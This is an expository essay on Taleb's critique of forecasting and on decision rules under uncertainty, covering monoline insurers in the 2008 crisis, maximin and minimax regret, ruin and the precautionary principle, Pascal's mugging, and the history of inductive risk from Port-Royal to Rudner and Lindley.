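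In the 2000s the monolines began to insure collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that banks assembled from slices of other debts, including mortgages to borrowers with poor credit. The insurer AIG had guaranteed many of the supposedly safest CDOs, but it pulled back after 2005 because it saw lending standards getting worse. The monolines took its place and insured tens of billions of dollars of CDOs.

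A bank that held an insured CDO seemed to have two protections. The first was that the mortgages came from many parts of the country. According to the FCIC, the US government commission that investigated the crisis, bankers expected successful loans in one region to make up for losses in another. The second was the insurer's promise to pay if the losses were still too large. When the housing market fell, borrowers across the country defaulted in large numbers, so the regions did not offset each other. The same defaults left the insurers owing far more than they had. The smallest insurer, ACA, announced in the fall of 2007 that its equity would be wiped out, and most of the others had gone out of business by 2011.

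The banks' claims on the insurers thus grew for the same reason that the insurers became unable to pay. ISDA gives the example of a bank that holds $5 billion of insured CDOs whose value falls to $3 billion. The insurance should now be worth $2 billion. If the bank expects to collect only a quarter of that, it has to deduct the other $1.5 billion from its earnings. From 2007 to 2010, the 12 banks deducted about $54 billion in this way. Merrill Lynch deducted $13.5 billion, more than a third of its 2006 equity. In 2009, UBS gave up insurance with a market value of $6.6 billion for about $2 billion.

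The $54 billion is an estimate of how much less the insurance was worth than it should have been. The insurance still reduced the banks' losses, though it did not cap them. ISDA points out that the banks would have lost even more without the policies, because the insurers absorbed some of the losses.

The banks could have discovered this weakness without predicting when house prices would fall, or how likely a fall was, by asking what would happen to the insurers if prices fell everywhere at once. ISDA lists this among the questions that better risk management would have raised, along with whether a demand for collateral might bankrupt an insurer instead of protecting its customers. This supports Taleb's view that people can learn more by examining their own position than by forecasting. But the banks would still have had to imagine a nationwide fall, and they would have needed a causal generalization,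 that an insurer with too little capital fails when most of its customers claim together.

### What is left of the claim to go beyond Hume

Hume's argument applies equally to all these generalizations. Reasoning does not show that water will run downhill tomorrow, or that courts will enforce contracts, any more than it shows that the market will stay calm. If the course of nature changed, sea walls would fail along with forecasts. Taleb's claim to have gone "way beyond" the problem of induction is therefore false if it means his advice works without induction.

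Taleb's defense also assumes that more and better evidence makes a generalization a better guide to the future, which Popper refused to accept. Without this assumption, Taleb could not say that it is safer to rely on water running downhill than on 50 years of river records, or prefer a hilltop to a riverbank. Russell accepted it, and so in practice did Hume, who wrote in the *Enquiry*'s section on miracles that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

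Taleb adds to Hume advice about how much to depend on each belief. Hume's wise man believes a well-supported generalization firmly and a poorly supported one weakly. Taleb also wants him to arrange his affairs so that he would lose little if the poorly supported one failed. This advice does not require a solution to Hume's problem, but it supports a weaker premise than the one in *The Black Swan*, namely that people can often know the limit on their own losses better than the size or probability of a rare event, provided that the event would not also remove the limit. For example, the woman by the river cannot find out how high the water will rise. She can still check whether her insurer has also insured everyone else in the valley and so might be unable to pay after a flood.

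## Choosing without probabilities: worst cases, ruin and precaution

Even if the woman by the river finds out that her insurer might fail, she still has to decide whether to move, and she has no usable figure for the chance of a flood. Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such decisions. To compare them, suppose a government must choose between letting everyone use a new technology (Proceed) and allowing only limited use (Restrict). The payoffs, in units of whatever the government values, are:

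| | The technology is safe | It causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | −50 |

### Rules that need no single probability

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule, or maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 under Proceed and −50 under Restrict, so Restrict is the maximin choice, and would be even if Proceed were worth 1,000,000 when the technology was safe.

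The statistician Leonard Savage proposed looking instead at regret, the gap between the payoff one gets and the best payoff one could have had in the same circumstances. A government that restricts the technology has a regret of 60 if the technology is safe, while one that proceeds has a regret of 950 if there is a disaster. Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it also favors Restrict.

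The economist Leonid Hurwicz wanted a compromise between looking only at the worst outcome and looking only at the best. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he presented his rule in February 1951 for cases in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision maker picks a weight a between 0 and 1 for the best outcome and gives the rest to the worst:

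score = a × best payoff + (1 − a) × worst payoff

Restrict has the higher score unless a is above about 0.94, so only a great optimist would proceed.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed a rule for people who can narrow a probability down to a set of values but not to one. The rule is to calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If the chance of disaster is between 1 and 10 percent, the lowest expected value is −10 for Proceed and 31 for Restrict, so the rule selects Restrict. If the chance is between 1 and 3 percent, the lowest expected value is 67 for Proceed and 37.3 for Restrict, so the rule selects Proceed. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

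Taleb and Pilpel reason in a similar way about three-card monte, a street game in which the player tries to pick the right card out of three. With an honest dealer, the player would win a third of the time. But the dealer may be cheating, so the player's chance of winning could be anywhere from zero to a third, and they advise refusing the bet.

A more permissive rule for sets of probabilities, called maximality, prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. With a range of 1 to 10 percent, it ranks neither option above the other, because Proceed does better at 1 percent and Restrict does better at 10. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that people can then choose on other moral grounds. Bradley applies rules of this kind to climate policy in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, and reaches largely negative conclusions about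 how much they can help.

### What is wrong with these rules

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a counterexample to maximin in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. You and a friend find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and neither of you knows what is in it. Your friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. Under maximin, you should refuse, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny.

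Minimax regret has a different fault. Adding an option can reverse its ranking of two others, as Gray's *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* points out. Suppose the government could also subsidize the technology, with a payoff of 1,000 if it is safe and −5,000 in a disaster. The largest regret is now 4,950 for the subsidy, 960 for Restrict and 950 for Proceed. Under minimax regret, the government should therefore reject the subsidy and proceed, although it would have restricted the technology if the subsidy had not been an option.

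Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. If one option yields 100, 50 or 0 in three possible situations and another yields 100, 0 or 0, the first is never worse and sometimes better, yet the two have the same score. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes this conflict and looks for a rule that also counts the outcomes in between.

The principle of insufficient reason treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them, so its answer depends on how we divide them up. If we list only safety and disaster, it favors Restrict, with an expected payoff of −5 compared with −450 for Proceed. If we list 20 ways for the technology to be safe and one way for it to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster becomes 1 in 21 and the principle favors Proceed.

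These faults are hard to repair all at once. Schwarz reports a proof by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that no rule can meet five conditions that all look reasonable when we have no probabilities:

- If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Adding an option does not change how two others compare.
- An option that is never worse than another and sometimes better is preferable.
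- With only two options, it makes no difference if they have the same payoffs with two of the possible situations swapped.
- Dividing one possible situation into two makes no difference.

Schwarz concludes that we need probabilities, and he doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Economists such as Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that we could also infer probabilities from how his two Labrador retrievers choose to respond to cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't make the probabilities reliable. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who doubted that anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year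 3000.

Both sides have a point. Anyone can produce a probability if pressed, but it may be worthless. Sunstein also thinks, however, that complete ignorance is rare and that officials can often say a probability lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent. A range like that is enough for some decisions.

### How a large loss lowers the threshold

If p is the chance of disaster, the expected values in the table are

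Proceed: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

Restrict: 40 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 40 − 90p

These are equal when 1,010p = 60, so the break-even probability is about 5.9 percent. Expected value favors Restrict only above that figure, whereas maximin and minimax regret favor it however small p is. Now let G be what the government gives up by restricting a safe technology, and L what it saves by restricting a dangerous one. Then

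break-even probability = G / (G + L)

In the table G is 60 and L is 950. If we make the disaster under Proceed worse and leave everything else alone, the break-even probability falls:

| Payoff of Proceed in a disaster | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 5.9% |
| −10,000 | 0.6% |
| −100,000 | 0.06% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.006% |

Suppose the disaster would cost 100,000, and two advisers put its probability at 1 percent and 30 percent. They disagree by a factor of 30, but the government should restrict the technology whichever of them is right. When a loss is large enough, we only need to know whether its probability exceeds a low threshold. This is the best case for Taleb's advice to look at consequences, and it uses only ordinary expected value.

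Sunstein recommends a similar method, break-even analysis, when officials know the range of possible benefits but not how likely each is. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. The method fails when the range includes both huge net gains and huge net losses.

The threshold depends on G as well as L, so the government can't look only at the disaster. If restricting a safe technology gave up 5,000 instead of 60, the threshold for a loss of 100,000 would rise from 0.06 percent to 4.8 percent. A very low threshold is also hard to apply. For an event that has never happened, few people could tell a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is above 0.06 percent, from one of 1 in 10,000, which is below it. It would take about 5,000 independent trials without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability per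 trial is below 0.06 percent.

It therefore matters a great deal who has to supply the evidence. If the government restricts each technology until someone shows that its risk is below the threshold, it may restrict many harmless ones for a long time. If it waits until someone shows that the risk is above the threshold, that evidence may come only when the disaster happens.

### Losses without a limit

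Taleb and Pilpel argue that maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule all require outcomes with limits. This matters for their risk managers, who have no reliable probability for a disaster and might otherwise use these worst-case rules. A trader who sells a call option on shares he doesn't own loses more the higher their price climbs, so no loss is the largest possible. If his other options also have unlimited losses, maximin has no worst outcomes to compare. His regret has no maximum either, and Hurwicz's rule can't give the trade a finite score if it puts any weight on the worst case.

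The problem is narrower than Taleb and Pilpel suggest. The trader can decline to sell the option, which caps his loss on it at zero, so under maximin he should decline. The rules fail only when every choice has an unlimited loss. Taleb and Pilpel think physical and social systems have limits, and even the trader can't lose more than he owns before he goes bankrupt and his creditors bear the rest. In practice, the difficulty is usually that nobody knows where the limit is, or that it is so remote that every choice's worst case looks the same.

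They advise making sure of surviving the black swan and call this "our only recourse", although someone signing as "P." doubts that it is in a note in the draft. The advice replaces the search for the least bad outcome with a simpler test of whether an option could lead to an irrecoverable loss.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

Ten years later, Taleb developed this test in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), written with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady and the complexity researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They take the idea of ruin from insurance mathematics and call it an "absorbing barrier", because a process that hits it stops there, however promising its future was. A gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species cannot recover.

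A bet with a good average result can be a bad one to repeat if it risks ruin. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and stakes all his money each round on a bet that doubles it 60 percent of the time and otherwise loses it all. Each round increases his expected wealth by 20 percent, so after ten rounds it is about $619. But he has a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent chance that he has $102,400.

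Small risks of ruin also add up. If the chance of ruin is p a year, independently each year, the chance of ruin within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Someone who accepts a 0.1 percent risk this year will presumably accept it again every year for a thousand years. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

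The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the risk keeps recurring at a level that doesn't fall toward zero. If the annual risk starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, the chance that it ever causes ruin is only about 9.5 percent. If people run the risk only once, the chance stays at 0.1 percent. The argument is stronger against a policy of accepting every small risk than against accepting any one of them.

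Calling ruin "inevitable" also obscures how soon it is likely to come. A constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one of 0.01 percent both lead to ruin eventually, but on average the first takes about 1,000 years and the second about 10,000. If humanity faces some yearly risk of extinction whatever it does, such as the risk from asteroids, ruin is certain in the long run under every policy, and we have to compare policies by how long they postpone it.

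### The precautionary principle of 2014

Precautionary principles are older than this paper, and Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* describes the strictest versions as rejecting new technologies and policies until someone shows that they are safe. Taleb and colleagues want a version that applies to far fewer cases. They argue that if an action might cause severe harm to public health or the environment on a global scale, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the people proposing it must prove that it is.

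They support it by arguing that permanent destruction does infinite harm, since they measure harm by how much destruction there is and how long it lasts. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can make up for it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin.

This argument implausibly makes a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin exactly as bad as one with an even chance, because it treats every chance of ruin as infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues also say that gains are necessarily finite, but by their own measure a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite too. A better version of the principle would avoid infinite values and rank options by their chance of ruin first, using other losses and gains only to break ties. It would rank a one-in-a-million chance of ruin above an even chance, but it would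 also require accepting any other loss, however great, for the slightest reduction in the chance of ruin.

They limit the principle to harms that are both fat-tailed and "systemic", meaning able to spread through the whole system. They think scientists can tell whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of the system are connected, without knowing what the harm would be or how likely it is. A small number of nuclear power plants falls outside the principle because the damage from an accident would be local, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. Vaccines also fall outside it. They argue that genetically modified crops fall under it because the plants can crossbreed with wild relatives, after which nobody could remove the changes, and because huge areas grow the same crop. In 2014 almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified.

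Some critics with a scientific background disputed the last example. Parrott Lab, a research group at the University of Georgia, objected that the paper ignores biological constraints on how such a catastrophe could happen. The blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and naive about biology. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) replied to another such critic that they had not carried out a statistical analysis of biological evidence. That describes their method fairly. But the principle applies to these crops only if a modified gene could spread and do harm worldwide, which is a question about plants that probability theory can't answer.

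Their point about scepticism is stronger. Doubting a climate model's accuracy is a reason for more precaution, though people who distrust the models often conclude that there is less reason to act. Suppose a model puts ruinous warming five standard deviations above its average forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching that level is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the model's errors are twice as large as its makers think, that level is only two and a half standard deviations away, and the chance is about 1 in 160. The argument doesn't apply to sceptics who think the average forecast is too high, because lowering the forecast makes ruinous warming less likely.

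### When restriction can also end in disaster

The first table makes Restrict look safe. Sunstein warns that eliminating one worst case can create new risks that are just as uncertain, or give up benefits so large that he calls them "miracles". One of his examples is that strict regulation of genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Suppose that restricting the technology could lead to a famine that the technology would have prevented:

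| | No disaster | The technology causes a disaster | There is a famine without the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | −50 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst case of −1,000, so maximin does not rank one above the other. A common way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which are 100 for Proceed and −50 for Restrict. With this tie-break, the cautious rule now selects Proceed.

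The low-threshold argument also changes. If either disaster would mean a loss of 100,000, Restrict has the higher expected value only if the technological disaster is more probable than the famine by about 0.06 percentage points. We then have to compare two small probabilities. The argument was meant to avoid such estimates by requiring only that the technology's risk exceed a low threshold.

Taleb and colleagues call the famine argument "a deceitful strategy" and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They argue that hunger results from bad economic and agricultural policies, and that the United States could feed two-thirds of a billion people with the corn it turns into ethanol. They think governments have other ways to prevent famine, and that a famine, though terrible, would not permanently ruin humanity. They also prefer precautions that remove a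 source of danger to those that add something new, because additions have side effects.

This reply is good when a third option exists and the disaster that restriction might cause is local. It doesn't help when both options carry a risk of ruin, for example if a technology might cause a global catastrophe but might also be the only defense against another.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, also calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under certain conditions. His later paper starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who defended the rule for situations with three features: nobody can rely on probabilities, the person choosing cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes she could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a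 precautionary principle on these conditions and applied it to climate change and genetically modified crops.

Sunstein replies that the advice is close to trivial when people care very little about the gains they give up, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. In most real disputes, people care a great deal about those gains. He imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still serious hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of occurring. Each is expensive to eliminate. If the society followed maximin, it would start with the catastrophes and might have nothing left for the hazards that were almost certain to occur.

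He still supports precaution in some cases. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it, since we can often answer both without probabilities. If one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15, maximin selects the first. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and 15 is much better than 10. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if we end up taking too many, when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

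### Pascal's mugging and the return of probability

If any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can dictate what we do. A version of this problem is called Pascal's mugging, a name that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to give the deal a positive expected value. In the version with ruin, a stranger threatens to destroy humanity unless you give him $5. A second stranger could threaten to do the same if you pay, and then both choices would carry some chance of ruin.

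*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) proves that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features, so a better formula alone won't solve the problem. Suppose you are certain to receive a benefit. Someone offers to multiply it by a million if you accept a 1 percent chance of getting nothing, then by another million if you accept a further 1 percent reduction in your chance of success, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 trades your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 500 million.

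Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every trade. They call it timid if it refuses one, because it then gives up a payoff a million times larger to avoid a slight increase in risk. The remaining option is to deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, so that each trade is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first. Taleb and colleagues choose timidity where ruin is at stake, since they would give up any finite gain to avoid a slight increase in the chance of ruin.

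They do try to exclude imaginary catastrophes. One critic's example is the Loch Ness monster, which nobody has proved doesn't exist. They answer that any harm it could do would be confined to Loch Ness. Some people object that precaution would forbid crossing the road, and the reply is that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They also reject the worry that scratching your nose could set off a chain of events that ends life on earth, because life has survived trillions of such small disturbances.

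The first two replies need no probabilities, because they rely on a limit to the harm. The third depends on induction from a long record to a low probability. Taleb and colleagues make the same concession about thin-tailed risks when they call an increase in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "not quite worrisome". If ruin were infinitely bad, even 10⁻⁴⁰ would be intolerable, but in practice they ignore some probabilities of ruin as too small.

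Gardiner is more open about this. He limits his principle to threats that are in some sense realistic, which excludes the mugger. Sunstein points out in a footnote that if we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, we must be able to say something about its probability. But we don't need a precise figure, because we can dismiss the mugger's threat without deciding whether its probability is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰.

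New technologies are the hard cases because they have no long record, and our background knowledge may not be enough to tell whether a disaster is realistic. Wherever officials set the threshold for a realistic threat, some threats will fall near it, and if they set it too low, they will have to act on nearly every threat. Vermeule mentions the Bush administration's "one percent" doctrine, under which even a tiny risk of terrorism justified countermeasures.

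A threshold for single risks can also be too high, because small risks accumulate. A government that ignored every risk of ruin of 0.1 percent or less could run a thousand independent such risks, each at the limit, and face a 63 percent chance of ruin. A limit on the total risk would work better, but the government would then need at least a rough estimate of each small risk to add them up.

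## Earlier theories of the cost of error, and the charge of relabeling

People weighed the consequences of mistakes long before Wald and Savage proposed their rules or insurers calculated the chance of ruin. Several statisticians and economists who reviewed *The Black Swan* thought Taleb had mostly given old ideas new names. The oldest of these ideas appears in a French textbook of 1662.

### Thunder and the wager

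In the last chapter of their textbook, the *Port-Royal Logic*, the theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complain that people who fear a harm usually consider how bad it would be and forget to ask how likely it is. Some people are terrified of thunder because it might kill them. Arnauld and Nicole answer that thunder kills at most one person in two million, so hardly any violent death is rarer. They also mention a princess who had heard of people crushed by falling ceilings and would not enter a house until someone had inspected it. They conclude that fear should be in proportion to the probability of a harm as well as its size.

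They reason about gains in the same way. If ten people each put a crown into a pot and one of them wins it all, each has nine chances in ten of losing one crown and one chance in ten of winning nine. The expected value is zero, so the game is fair.

This advice is nearly the reverse of Taleb's, since Arnauld and Nicole are correcting people who look only at consequences. But lightning suits their method, because one strike rarely kills more than a few people and a count of past deaths is therefore a good guide to future ones. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb objects to comparing thin-tailed causes of death such as lightning with causes that multiply, such as epidemics. One epidemic can kill more people in a year than the same kind of disease killed in the previous fifty years, and then the count of past deaths is a poor guide.

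Arnauld and Nicole allowed one exception, for salvation. They thought it was infinite, so the slightest help toward it was worth more than all the goods of this world. Their friend Blaise Pascal had worked out a similar argument in notes published after his death as the *Pensées* (1670). Pascal argued that everyone has to bet on whether God exists, since refusing to bet amounts to betting against. Someone who bets on God gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses something finite if not. The expected gain is therefore infinite however small the probability that God exists, as long as it is above zero.

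In *The Black Swan*, Taleb discusses Pascal's wager when he recommends focusing on consequences. He thinks it is bad theology, but he likes the idea of deciding without having to understand the probability of a rare event. The wager is a poor model for this, because the probability stops mattering only when the prize is infinite, as in the argument that ruin does infinite harm. With finite payoffs the probability matters, as Arnauld and Nicole held. Denis Diderot also remarked that an imam could reason the same way for a different religion.

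### Choosing which error to risk

The American philosopher William James was more worried about what people lose by being too careful. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he answered the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who talks himself into believing an old ship is safe, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. James replied that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

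Taleb and Pilpel credit James with these two aims, which Levi's acceptance rule weighs against each other. James, though, was comparing errors of belief. In the shipowner's case, it also matters to Taleb that the mistake kills the passengers but leaves the owner unharmed, so the owner has little reason to be careful.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated the choice between errors mathematically. They looked for rules of behavior that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, and did not hope to learn whether any particular hypothesis was true. Neyman later called this approach "inductive behavior".

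Suppose a factory tests each batch of a drug for a poison. Readings average 0 for safe batches and 3 for dangerous ones, and both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The factory throws away every batch with a reading above some limit.

| Limit | Safe batches thrown away | Dangerous batches sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.13% |

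A lower limit protects patients but wastes good drugs. Neyman and Pearson asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They answered that mathematics can only show how to control the two risks, and that the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

Taleb (2008), in *Real Life Is Not A Casino*, complains that science works with right and wrong answers at a set confidence level, "stripped of consequences". This fairly describes researchers who use a 5 percent error rate whatever the subject, but Neyman and Pearson had told them to consider the consequences. Neyman and Pearson's method does have a gap that matters to Taleb, because it controls how often people make each kind of error, and those rates are the same whether a dangerous batch would poison ten people or ten thousand.

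### How sure is sure enough?

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the cost of error part of the philosophy of science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
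4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is a value judgment.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner argued that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by how serious the consequences of each error would be.

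In *Real Life Is Not A Casino*, Taleb supposes that most people would take a headache pill that was "effective" at a 95 percent confidence level, but hopes they would refuse one that was "not lethal" at the same level. Rudner had made this point 55 years earlier, also with a drug.

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He denied the first step of Rudner's argument and argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. A single hypothesis can matter to many decisions, each with its own cost of error, so no one level of evidence is right for all of them. Suppose a laboratory reports a 99.9 percent probability that a batch of vaccine is safe. A hospital that requires 99.99 percent for children can reject the batch, while a zoo that requires 99 percent for its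 monkeys can use it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9 percent has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that 99.9 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. He may be right about the logic, but the hospital still needs to know how far it can trust the figure. If the laboratory can only say that the probability lies between 99 and 99.999 percent, that is precise enough for the zoo to decide but not for the hospital. Jeffrey's division of labor works only when scientists have a usable probability to report, so Taleb's doubts about the probabilities of rare events count against it.

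### The plant

Suppose that acting on a hypothesis H brings a gain of B if H is true and a loss of C if H is false, while not acting brings neither. By the same break-even formula as for the new technology, acting has the higher expected value when the chance that H is false is below B / (B + C). If p is the probability that H is true, this means

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. Rudner's point follows directly, since a larger C brings the threshold closer to 1.

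Taleb gives the example of a person who won't eat a plant despite being 99 percent sure that it is harmless. Suppose the meal is worth 1 and poisoning is worth −10,000. She would then have to be more than 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99 percent, sure that the plant was harmless for eating it to be worthwhile. At 99 percent, the expected value of eating is 0.99 − 100, or about −99, so ordinary expected value is enough to justify her refusal.

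The formula also covers Taleb's other example, a person who accepts a bet with a 0.1 percent chance of winning. If he stakes 1 to win 2,000, his threshold is 1/2,001, or about 0.05 percent. If the person with the plant were starving, so that the meal was worth 1,000 to her, her threshold would fall to about 91 percent and she should eat. Her belief about the plant is the same whether or not she is starving. That belief still matters, because if she were 99.999 percent sure the plant was safe, she could eat it as an ordinary snack.

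It is hard to know that one is above a threshold of 99.99 percent. Establishing this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would require about 30,000 people to eat the plant unharmed. A botanist who recognizes the species can do better, but only by drawing on other evidence.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies similar reasoning to a walker who may have seen a snake. On average, it is better to assume there is a snake whenever a detour would do less harm than the mean harm of walking on. If a bite is 10,000 times as bad as the detour, the walker should take the detour when the chance of a bite is above 1 in 10,000. The paper treats this as a reason to believe there is a snake. Jeffrey would have advised the walker to take the detour while still believing there was probably no snake.

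### What the statisticians said

In 2007 *The American Statistician* published three responses to *The Black Swan* and a reply by Taleb. MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* reprints extracts from all four. Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, found "little that is new to the profession" in the book and a good deal of error. He judged Taleb "maybe 20 percent wrong", but thought the errors led to serious overstatement about statistical practice. He still wanted statisticians to read the book, because few people had expressed these ideas so dramatically or connected them so well with history and philosophy.

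Robert Lund agreed with Taleb's central premise that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average. He was less impressed by Taleb's observation that the largest losses in Las Vegas, including one that followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter, had nothing to do with gambling. Lund asked what the casino's model was supposed to describe. Leaving out kidnapping does not make a model of roulette wrong, but an owner who uses that model to estimate all the casino's risks has made a mistake. Lund conceded that Taleb was mainly concerned with events missing from the data, not with defects in probability theory.

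The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book for its stimulating ideas. They also accused Taleb of ignoring Hume's warning about induction by concluding that all statisticians avoided outliers because a few he had met did.

In his reply, *Black Swans and the Domains of Statistics*, Taleb said he was criticizing statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He accepted that it had been astonishingly successful with measurement errors, gambling and quantum mechanics, and in applications where mistakes do little harm. He said it also works well for questions that depend on counting, as in a psychological experiment, where an outlier counts as one observation. But the payoffs of financial derivatives often depend on the square or cube of a quantity.

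In a sample of 99 ones and a single 10, the outlier makes up 1 percent of the observations, 9 percent of their sum, 50 percent of the sum of their squares and 91 percent of the sum of their cubes. A statistician who misjudged how often such outliers occur would make little error in estimating a count, but could make a large one in estimating a payoff that depends on cubes.

This defense is reasonable but much milder than the book. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb accuses almost all social scientists of falsely believing their tools could measure uncertainty, and calls the bell curve the "Great Intellectual Fraud". By 2008 he was blaming people who used statistics without understanding it. The statistician William Briggs, in *The limits of statistics*, quotes him praising professional statisticians as "remarkably introspective and self-critical". Briggs thought Taleb's central thesis was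 nearly the same as his own.

The profession knew about fat tails. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's *Dennis Lindley’s and Christian Robert’s reviews of The Black Swan*, a reader who had studied finance at Chicago in the late 1970s recalled that students there knew stock prices moved too wildly to fit a Gaussian. Eugene Fama had published the evidence in the 1960s. Another reader answered that no mainstream statistician had said loudly that statistics was not a safe basis for borrowing 30 times one's capital. Both readers can be right, because a fact can be well known to researchers and still have little effect on banks.

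### Lindley and the Bayesian answer

Dennis Lindley, who reviewed the book in 2008, was a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, in which people express all uncertainty as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. Gelman usually agreed with Lindley about statistics but not about Taleb. Gelman had enjoyed the book for its ideas and stories, and he thought Lindley had judged it by its statistical content.

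Bayesians have a standard treatment of the swans, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose we start with every possible proportion of white swans equally likely, and then see n white swans and no others. The probability that the next m swans are all white is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 white swans, the probability that the next one is white is 99.9 percent, but there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 isn't. A Bayesian who reasons this way never concludes that all swans are white. In *Making Decisions*, Lindley also advised leaving a little probability for almost anything, even for the moon being made of green cheese, because no evidence can change a probability of zero.

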